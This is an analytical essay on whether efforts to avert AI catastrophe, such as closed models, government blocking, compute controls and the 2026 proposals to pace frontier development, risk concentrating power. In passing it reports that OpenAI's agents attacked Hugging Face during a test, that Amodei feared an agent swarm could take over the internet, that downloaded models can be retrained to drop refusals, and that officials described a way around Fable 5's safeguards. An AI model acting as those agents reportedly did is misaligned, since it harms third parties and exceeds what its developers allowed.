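People who download a model can remove the safeguards its developer added. Anthropic, for example, runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers about bioweapons, and for some of its models this accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Someone running a downloaded model can leave out such a program and retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer can repair or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but can't do the same with an open model because it doesn't control the copies people have downloaded. For the same reason, no gatekeeper can take an open model away from honest users.

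Supporters reply that a new release adds little danger if similar models are already available. This is a good defence of releasing a small model like Muse Glimmer, but not of releasing a model that can do something dangerous that no available model can. Some developers instead let selected defenders use such a model first, but then the developer is again deciding who gets access.

Another objection is that publishing a model may give the most help to those who already own the most computing hardware. OpenAI's founders discussed a similar objection in January 2016, after a correspondent of Musk's criticised their plans for openness. Sutskever replied that publishing everything could make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally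 OK to not share the science" so long as everyone benefited from the results. Musk agreed, answering "Yup". Two years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't compete with Google, its open research might help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale.

Sutskever and Karpathy's point about published research also applies to published weights. A student and a technology company can download the same model, but the company can run a hundred thousand copies to the student's one. Meta was set to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Supporters of open weights can fairly say that the student is still better off with one copy than with none. So open weights protect people's independence better than they limit the power of the largest companies.

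### Meta's changes of position

Meta's commitment to open weights has varied. In July 2024, when Meta released a new version of its Llama model, Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI the path forward. He argued that it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and also said selling access to models wasn't Meta's business model.

The next year, Llama 4 disappointed users and Meta formed a new team to build superintelligence. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The new team's main model, Muse Spark, was closed, and Meta sold access to it.

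In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, within weeks. Zuckerberg said that independent directors would have to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. But according to Mint's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg calls for fewer US AI curbs*, it was unclear whether Meta would publish the weights of Watermelon, its next and more powerful model.

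If concentrated power was a reason to publish weights in 2024 and August 2026, it was also a reason to publish them while Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Danger alone doesn't explain Meta's changes of policy. Zuckerberg's remarks in 2025 suggest that Meta may have closed its models because they were becoming more dangerous, but by August 2026 it was planning to publish a model more capable than any Llama model. Meta's competitive position may explain more. A company that is behind can use free models to attract developers and put pressure on the leaders' prices, while a company with a leading model has more to gain by selling it. A commercial motive wouldn't refute the case for open weights, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't refute its warnings, but the possibility of one is a reason not to rely on Meta to keep publishing its best models.

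### What each justification has to show

This example shows how much someone has to believe to accept these arguments. Suppose that without a new laboratory, an existing rival has a 50% chance of dominating AI and, if it does, a 20% chance of abusing its power. The risk of abuse is then 10%. A new laboratory lowers the rival's chance of dominating to 35%, but it has a 25% chance of dominating AI itself and, if it does, a 10% chance of abusing its power. The total risk is now 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 9.5%.

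Founding the laboratory reduces the risk of abuse by only half a percentage point, so it does more harm than good if it raises the risk of an equally bad catastrophe by more than that. If it were certain that the founders would never abuse their power, the risk of abuse would fall to 7%, a reduction six times as large. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far the founders can be trusted, and OpenAI's founders couldn't agree on that.

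Anyone who uses this kind of argument has to show that the rival is worse, that building or releasing AI would reduce the rival's power, and that the benefit outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. To show that its rival is worse, a new laboratory has to include evidence that others can reliably remove the laboratory's own leaders. People who want to outrace China have strong evidence that an autocratic government would misuse AI. But they also need to show that racing widens America's lead even though Chinese companies can copy American advances, and that it is worth the extra danger even though export controls or an agreement might achieve the same thing more safely.

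Supporters of open weights have to show that control by a few companies is worse than giving everyone the model, including people who want to kill. They also have to show that publishing it would take power from those companies rather than mainly help whoever owns the most chips. Because nobody can recall a published model, they have to make this case again before each more capable model is released.

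## How fear of catastrophe is used to justify concentrated control

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back, and some people who fear catastrophe conclude that much more than open weights needs restricting. They argue that if one careless or malicious user could cause a disaster, it isn't enough for almost everyone to be responsible. Fewer people must then have access to the technology, and somebody must have the power to keep the rest away from it.

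In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could keep the method secret for a while, but others would soon rediscover it. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, governments would end up confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and paying informants. Bostrom thinks it was luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

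His hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or the world's economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

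The argument that this danger justifies concentrated control depends on three premises. The first is that the technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few people could do enormous harm. The second is that defence can't keep up, since otherwise people could protect themselves without restricting the technology. The third is that whoever enforces the restrictions is less dangerous than the people they restrain. Bostrom concentrates on the first two. He writes that he will say almost nothing about the downsides of control because they are well known, and that readers shouldn't infer that they are minor.

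### Keeping the best models for a chosen few

The mildest control is a developer's own decision about whom to sell to. In spring 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In June it opened Fable 5 to everyone but kept its sister model, Mythos 5, for the partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

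Restricting who can use a model reduces risk mainly by giving defenders time to fix flaws before criminals have a similar model. The developer gains the power to decide who counts as a defender, and the organisations it chooses are better protected than their competitors. The developer also keeps the unrestricted model for its own work.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objects most to that last advantage. In a thread quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he argued that a company that has the best model and wants the world to slow down should keep its own staff from using the model for frontier research. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and no dangerous imbalance of power would develop. He complained that Anthropic does the opposite. A company could answer that its rivals would overtake it and that its safety researchers need the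 best model too, but that doesn't justify letting the rest of its staff use the model to build a stronger one.

Howard (2023) had made a more general case three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow, supervised service. Those with full access, in his view, can retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build better ones, so they pull further ahead of everyone else.

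He then argued that if AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten civilisation, the restrictions are unnecessary, though tolerable. If it does, the gap between people with full access and people without it becomes so large that it could itself destroy society. So the restrictions would do the most damage in the situation they were meant for. Everyone who wanted power would try to steal a full model, get one through bribery or blackmail, or spend the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train one.

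That last step weakens his argument a little, because if models leak so easily, power won't stay with the few companies that first held it. Howard could reply that it would pass to thieves, governments and large corporations, which is not much better. He proposed regulating the use of AI but not its development, arguing that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this proposal, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Testing is a kind of use, but a rule that covered only products on sale would have applied too late to prevent the attack.

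Howard also thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was under 1%. Few people would rely on that figure now. His point about full access holds up better, because a developer that restricts its best model, for whatever reason, widens the gap he described. How much this matters depends on how long the restriction lasts and whether anyone outside the company helps decide who gets access.

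### Giving the government power to block a model

If companies shouldn't decide alone which models are too dangerous to release, the obvious alternative is for the government to decide. Amodei proposed this in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to airliners. An independent evaluator would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

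He wants to confine this power to those four risks and protect it against political favouritism. The evaluator could be a public agency or a private body that the government licenses and inspects. But he says governments may need harsher powers if AI comes to threaten humanity as a whole. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

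A blocking power could stop a reckless developer when voluntary promises wouldn't, but it would also give officials enormous leverage over the companies. Howard warned in 2023 that a licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology on the planet might become the most powerful group in the world. Amodei's aviation comparison is a partial answer, since aviation regulators have grounded dangerous aircraft for decades without coming to rule anyone. But an AI company that stays in its regulator's favour could gain a vast workforce of tireless AI systems, and an airline gains nothing comparable.

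That same month, the government showed it could block a model without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and notes that it covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off its two newest models for all customers to be sure of complying.

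The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026), although an American official confirmed to reporters that the department had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The only detailed account of the reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, which was trying to get the order withdrawn. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. By the company's account, this amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, which other companies' models would do without any trick. Anthropic said that by this standard almost no frontier developer could release a new model. Officials may have known something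 they didn't share, but neither the public nor Anthropic could check.

For part of June the government authorised release only to trusted partners it had chosen itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale. A government that can block sales in that period can do a company great harm without fining it. Ball added that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved companies.

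The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

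In this episode the government used a power it already had, which Congress could replace with a narrower one. So even someone who distrusts the government need not conclude that it should have no power to block models. Anthropic took this view and said it still wanted officials to be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The standard for blocking a model is hard to set. If it is low, officials can block almost anything. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers set it so high that critics doubted the government would ever block a model. The draft also let companies pay their own evaluators. After it leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

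### Building AI in a single project

A more drastic proposal is to have only one developer, run or closely supervised by a government. Western companies would no longer race each other, and security staff would have one set of models to guard instead of several. The project's leaders could pause development for safety work without falling behind a domestic competitor. They would gain control of the best AI, and so would whichever politician could appoint and dismiss them.

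In a 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked whether the West should have only one project to build artificial general intelligence. They thought that merging the West's AI companies would reduce racing within the West but might intensify the race with China, which would have more reason to feel threatened. They were also unsure whether a merger would improve security, because a government could protect a single project better, but foreign spies would try harder to get in. They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because there would no longer be several developers monitoring each other. They leaned against a single project, but thought it mattered more to make whichever arrangement came about a good one.

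Supporters of a single project can reply that a handful of chief executives is not much of a check either, and that a public project would at least answer to a legislature. But the legislature could hold the project to account only if it knew what was going on, and officials running a project created to keep dangerous knowledge secret could always cite that purpose as a reason to withhold information.

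The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for such a project, but Bostrom's account of it isn't very reassuring. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany was defeated. Most of them wanted international control of atomic energy after the war, but by then they no longer had control over the decisions.

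An international project would spread control among governments, so no single president could take it over. But the governments would have to agree to it, and in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on shared control of atomic energy. Even a joint institution would be what Bostrom calls a single point of failure, and Caplan feared a world government with no rivals for much the same reason.

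Control of a weapon can also pass quickly to people its designers never had in mind. Bostrom mentions that during the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters briefly held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear strike. That coup failed within days, but AI could be far more useful than a nuclear arsenal to someone trying to govern a country after seizing it.

### Watching everyone or watching the chips

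None of these controls would help if one person could cause a catastrophe with equipment found in any home. Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which would mean more than 8,000 people today. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation would not last long.

Persuading or treating half of these people would reduce the risk by much less than half, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, and the number needed could be anything from one to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the attackers to 500 prevents the disaster only if it would have taken more than 500, and the chance of that is about 10%. Bostrom gives a similar estimate, 5 or 10%.

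He therefore concludes that full protection against such a technology would require "preventive policing", which means monitoring people closely enough to stop nearly everyone who starts preparing an attack. It would also require a global government strong enough to make every country do this, since a single country that refused would endanger all the others. He compares a country that declined because it valued its citizens' privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

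To illustrate such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers check anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. The sarcastic names suggest that he isn't recommending it, and he doesn't say whether it would be good overall. But he claims that the protection it offers is a considerable reason in its favour, in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

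Bostrom also argues that governments might need to build a surveillance system before a clear threat appears, and leave it mostly unused. Building it would take years, whereas instructions for misusing a new discovery might appear online within days of the discovery's publication. He admits that the system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if nobody intended to activate it. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can see the recordings. He also argues that a system built calmly might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would build in a crisis. He thinks the system might be worth having even if it raised the risk of tyranny.

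Such a safeguard would work only as long as the parties stayed independent, and a government that could watch everyone would be well placed to end their independence. Bostrom's argument doesn't require the controlling power to be legitimate. He writes that a single dominant superpower that imposed order on the rest of the world would be enough as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

Most people who want global control of AI propose monitoring the hardware rather than people's homes. Governments could license the sale of advanced chips, require large data centres to report what they are training, and have inspectors check the reports. This would make it harder to train a dangerous model in secret, but it would also give whoever issued the licences power over a resource that most of the economy may come to depend on.

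Opponents reply that such a regime would be draconian and could create its own irreversible danger. They argue that people who call for a slowdown often present a false choice between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay. If the slowdown depends on strict control of the world's computing, whoever runs the controls could use them to make an authoritarian government permanent. This risk is greater when democracies are already weakening, and the result could be worse than extinction because it could involve vast, inescapable suffering.

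Supporters of controls on AI chips usually reply that governments already control uranium, and few people call that tyranny. International inspectors check that civilian nuclear fuel doesn't end up in bombs, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Critics point out that uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can guard the fuel without asking what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have thousands of harmless uses, and nobody knows how to detect the dangerous uses while keeping the others private.

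Supporters of controls can reply that inspectors could leave small users alone as long as frontier training still needs large numbers of chips. Even some critics of strict controls accept export restrictions and rules that make sellers of computing power identify their customers.

This is a good answer for today's frontier models, but it gets weaker with time. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $125 million in two years and $16 million in four. To keep that level of ability out of dangerous hands, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. Howard's essay describes how this monitoring might extend to personal computers, since he thought volunteers could train large models together over the internet on the graphics chips in gaming computers.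 He quoted Yo Shavit, a researcher who studied how to verify rules on AI chips and wrote that policing citizens' personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

The nuclear precedent also supports the critics in one respect. Most people think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the world safer by stopping most countries from building bombs, but it let the five governments that already had the most destructive weapons keep them.

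### Strengthening society's defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that preventing catastrophe depends on keeping AI in a few hands. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience means many modest defences in different parts of society, such as patching software, screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. They also argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things worse.

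A 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Once a model leaks or a rival builds an equivalent, the protection is gone. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, summarises three further objections in the essay. Extraordinary measures tend to restrict people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, they limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of government. The June order against Anthropic fits at least the first and last descriptions.

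This disagreement is mostly about the second premise, that defence can't keep up. Defence often keeps up in cybersecurity, but much less easily against a new virus. Bostrom supports many of the same measures, including background checks on staff and better tracking of laboratory materials, but warns that they protect against only some possible disasters, and perhaps only for a time.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor rule when the first demonstration could kill millions. The essay concedes that resilience requires action by far more people than nonproliferation does, and that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. It predicts that if they don't invest, they may have to fall back on more onerous and less effective measures. Resilience therefore still depends on a slow government doing many things well, while nonproliferation depends on it doing one thing very well and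 not abusing the power it gains.

### Why safety strategies look like a bid for power

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking. He meant that its strategies tend to increase its own power, not that its members are greedy or insincere. They raise money, take jobs in government, try to influence the leading laboratories and, in some cases, found new ones. He expected this to provoke resistance, because people have good reason to be wary of a group that gathers power and promises to use it well. He therefore wanted the community to put more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing institutions that keep power from becoming too concentrated.

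Every political movement seeks influence, and one that refused to would achieve nothing. Environmental campaigners also raise money and place their allies in ministries, but they mostly want governments to restrict pollution and don't usually want to run the oil companies. Some people who fear AI, however, have concluded that they should build the most powerful AI and decide who may use it. Ngo's criticism of them is hard to dismiss. It applies much less to someone who wants a ban on superintelligence that binds everyone, although somebody would still have to enforce the ban.

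### When a control does more harm than good

Suppose a government is considering strict licensing of AI chips. This example uses invented figures, treats a catastrophe and a lasting tyranny as equally bad, and assumes that they can't both happen.

| | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 4% |
| Lasting tyranny | 3% | 8% |
| Either | 13% | 12% |

The control lowers the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by five, so it is barely worthwhile. If it raised the risk of tyranny by seven points, it would do more harm than good.

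The most important estimate here is how much the control adds to the risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks it adds two percentage points should support the control even if it worked only half as well, because it would still cut the risk of catastrophe by three points. Someone who thinks it adds 12 should oppose the control even if it worked perfectly, because the risk of catastrophe is only ten points to begin with. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about the control because one trusts the enforcer more than the other does.

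Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would weaken the case for the control. If better defences had already halved the risk of catastrophe to 5%, and the control still removed three-fifths of what was left, it would prevent only three percentage points of risk, which would not justify adding five points to the risk of tyranny. Bostrom's argument about timing supports the control, because if frightened governments would otherwise build something worse after the first disaster, the risk of tyranny without the control might be 6% instead of 3%, and the control would add only two points.

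Supporters of a control often try to improve it by closing loopholes. In this example, closing enough loopholes to remove four-fifths of the risk of catastrophe, instead of three-fifths, would lower that risk by another two points. Court review, an expiry date or divided authority would help more if they cut the added risk of tyranny by three points, from five to two.

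## Whether rules can limit both dangers: the 2026 proposals to slow development

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their staff proposed rules for slowing the development of frontier models. Such a rule lets somebody tell developers to wait, so it could reduce the risk of catastrophe but also concentrate power. Which effect is larger depends on details that the proposals often leave out.

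### What the companies and their staff proposed

Employees of the leading AI companies acted first. On 28 July, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories wanted the option to slow down in case the technology advanced too fast for the people building it to keep up, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

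By August, Hassabis was suggesting a regulator like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American stockbrokers pay for FINRA and must obey its rules, and a government agency supervises it. Sacks objected that an AI version wouldn't really be self-regulation, because it would report to the government and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted delays that would let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him at length and approvingly. Sacks may be right about the delays, but people who don't trust AI companies to regulate themselves should find government supervision reassuring.

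Amodei's essay of 12 September argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two would be very useful now. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments negotiate with autocracies. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators.

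On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures requires developers to slow down. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

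Two months later he wanted a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for one. HotAir (2026), an opinion piece otherwise hostile to him, summarises them in detail:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control, and the government could block training as well as release.
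- Evaluators with roughly the access of employees would work inside every frontier developer.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.
- An agency would set levels of capability that no model could pass without matching safety and security measures.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow development most when AI was improving fastest, because the delay depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a developer needs six months to build its next model with the newest one's help, and works half as fast with the previous one. A three-month wait before using the newest model then delays the next one by six weeks. Now suppose AI has become so good at research that the next model takes only one month, and the developer works a tenth as fast with the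 previous model. With the same wait, the next model takes 3.7 months, almost four times as long.

It would also stop a company from immediately using its best model to build a better one while its rivals had neither. Jeremy Howard had asked for a permanent version of this restraint. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. In the example with the six-month schedule, that wait would delay the next model by a week.

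Altman and Brockman published their memo on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want developers to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to prove their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. For a text of N words, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8.

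Every developer could report such a number, but a model can be good at predicting words without being equally good at hacking or persuasion. OpenAI would use the score alongside other tests. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the memo doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

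Hassabis backed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. But VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Smaller AI companies objected that a slowdown would help the leading companies stay ahead. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown arranged privately was "not a neutral safety policy", because it would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power, money and customers. The search company Perplexity recommended scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports both statements, along with a warning from Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal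 Trade Commission, that rivals locked out of a market can only sell themselves to the leaders or close.

Cohere and Perplexity have commercial reasons to say this, as Anthropic does to say the opposite. Cohere and Perplexity are right about a freeze, which would leave everyone in the same place while it lasted, but Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Frosst's complaint about private coordination is harder to answer, because the September essay asked competing companies to set limits together, though it accepted that some of this would need government support.

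Vice President Vance called it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and said it came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that none of the companies supporting Amodei had named a model it would delay. Anthropic later delayed training by six weeks, which partly addressed that complaint but left open who would benefit from a law.

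After the November essay, Sacks objected more specifically that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had already attacked the bill that Anthropic circulated privately in October, which counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the bill's threshold.

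This is a good objection, because any fixed line, such as the 10²⁶ that California and New York use, catches more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. A bill meant only for the leaders could use a line that rises with the frontier, or add a revenue threshold. Sacks conceded in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Amodei replied in November that the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. "Disproportionately" allows some of it to fall on other companies, so a small developer would want to see the threshold in the bill.

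Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects less to the proposals than to who is making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere and his ideas are potentially good. But he argues that they all benefit Anthropic, that the company will revise them if they get in its way, and that the industry shouldn't shape its own regulation. He would prefer existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. That would give Anthropic less influence over the rules, but liability works mainly after harm has occurred, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

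### Whether slowing only the leaders helps their rivals

Amodei had answered the general objection in August, in a social media exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He called it "a false choice" to say that people must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of the law, because models improve so much with scale. In his view, open weights help somewhat but shift power to whoever has the most chips, and fair rules could restrain those companies too. He compared such rules to formal courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

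The comparison supports regulation by an independent body, but not letting the parties write the law, and Anthropic has drafted a bill. As evidence of good faith, Amodei said that California's SB 53 and SB 1047 completely exempt companies below a certain size. He slightly overstated this, since SB 53 puts some duties on smaller developers whose models are large enough. But he was right that both bills were aimed at the biggest developers.

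He would slow the very best models and leave alone the companies that are catching up. His claim that this would hurt the leaders' business and help challengers, including those that publish open weights, can be tested with arithmetic.

Suppose the leaders gain 15 points a year on some index of AI ability, and a follower gains the same if nobody interferes with it. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute in the United Arab Emirates that develops open models, told NPR that its model was about six months behind the best American ones. A follower six months behind would trail by 7.5 points.

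| What happens | Leaders' gain in a year | Follower's gain in a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Everyone stops | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Only the leaders go at half speed | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Only the leaders go at half speed, and the follower copies them six months later | 7.5 | 11.25 | 3.75 |

A freeze preserves the gap, as Bellamy fears. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed something close to a freeze, in which the United States and China would agree to stop training and releasing new models until both countries can keep AI under control. Slowing everyone by half also leaves the gap at 7.5 points, but the follower would need a year instead of six months to reach the leaders' current level. If the leaders alone slow down that much, the gap closes in a year, so Amodei's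 claim holds for a follower that makes its own progress.

It fails for a follower that depends entirely on the leaders' discoveries. That follower continues at full speed for six months while it copies what the leaders did before the slowdown, then slows down too, so the gap halves but never closes. Real followers are probably somewhere in between, because they do their own research but also read the leaders' papers and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to "crack down on distillation" to hold China back. If a crackdown also stopped American start-ups from training on those outputs, slowing the leaders would help the start-ups less than intended.

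It matters just as much whether the rule covers the follower once it catches up. If the follower is still exempt, it becomes the new leader and progress returns to 15 points a year, so the slowdown delays the frontier by only six months. The rule therefore has to cover followers as soon as they catch up, which leaves regulators with more frontier companies to watch. Having more companies at the frontier disperses power, but it helps prevent catastrophe only if the newcomers are careful. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June warning that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could make everyone less safe. In August, Amodei presented much the same effect as an advantage. Both can be true, because the effect depends on how careful the follower is.

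Chinese developers are followers too, and an American law wouldn't bind them when they caught up. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On the same index, a lead of that size would disappear in one or two years if only American companies slowed to half speed. He therefore combines pacing with the export controls he already favoured and a block on China's remote use of data centres abroad. He wrote in September that any global agreement would need "ironclad verifiability" or would have to be so limited that cheating wouldn't be "militarily existential".

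### Why rival companies may not agree to slow down

The developers could start sooner if they agreed among themselves, but American law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, a court will normally hold the agreement illegal "per se", without asking about their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

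Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow who specialises in antitrust, thinks a joint pause might fall into the per se category, since competitors would be agreeing to develop and sell less. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for people.

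A company that pauses alone doesn't break antitrust law because it has made no agreement with its competitors, but Felstead thinks this would achieve little. An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other companies, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. He considers a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend in court, although one company's failed test would still hold up another company's model. A company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damages, so a cautious lawyer might advise against joining a pause.

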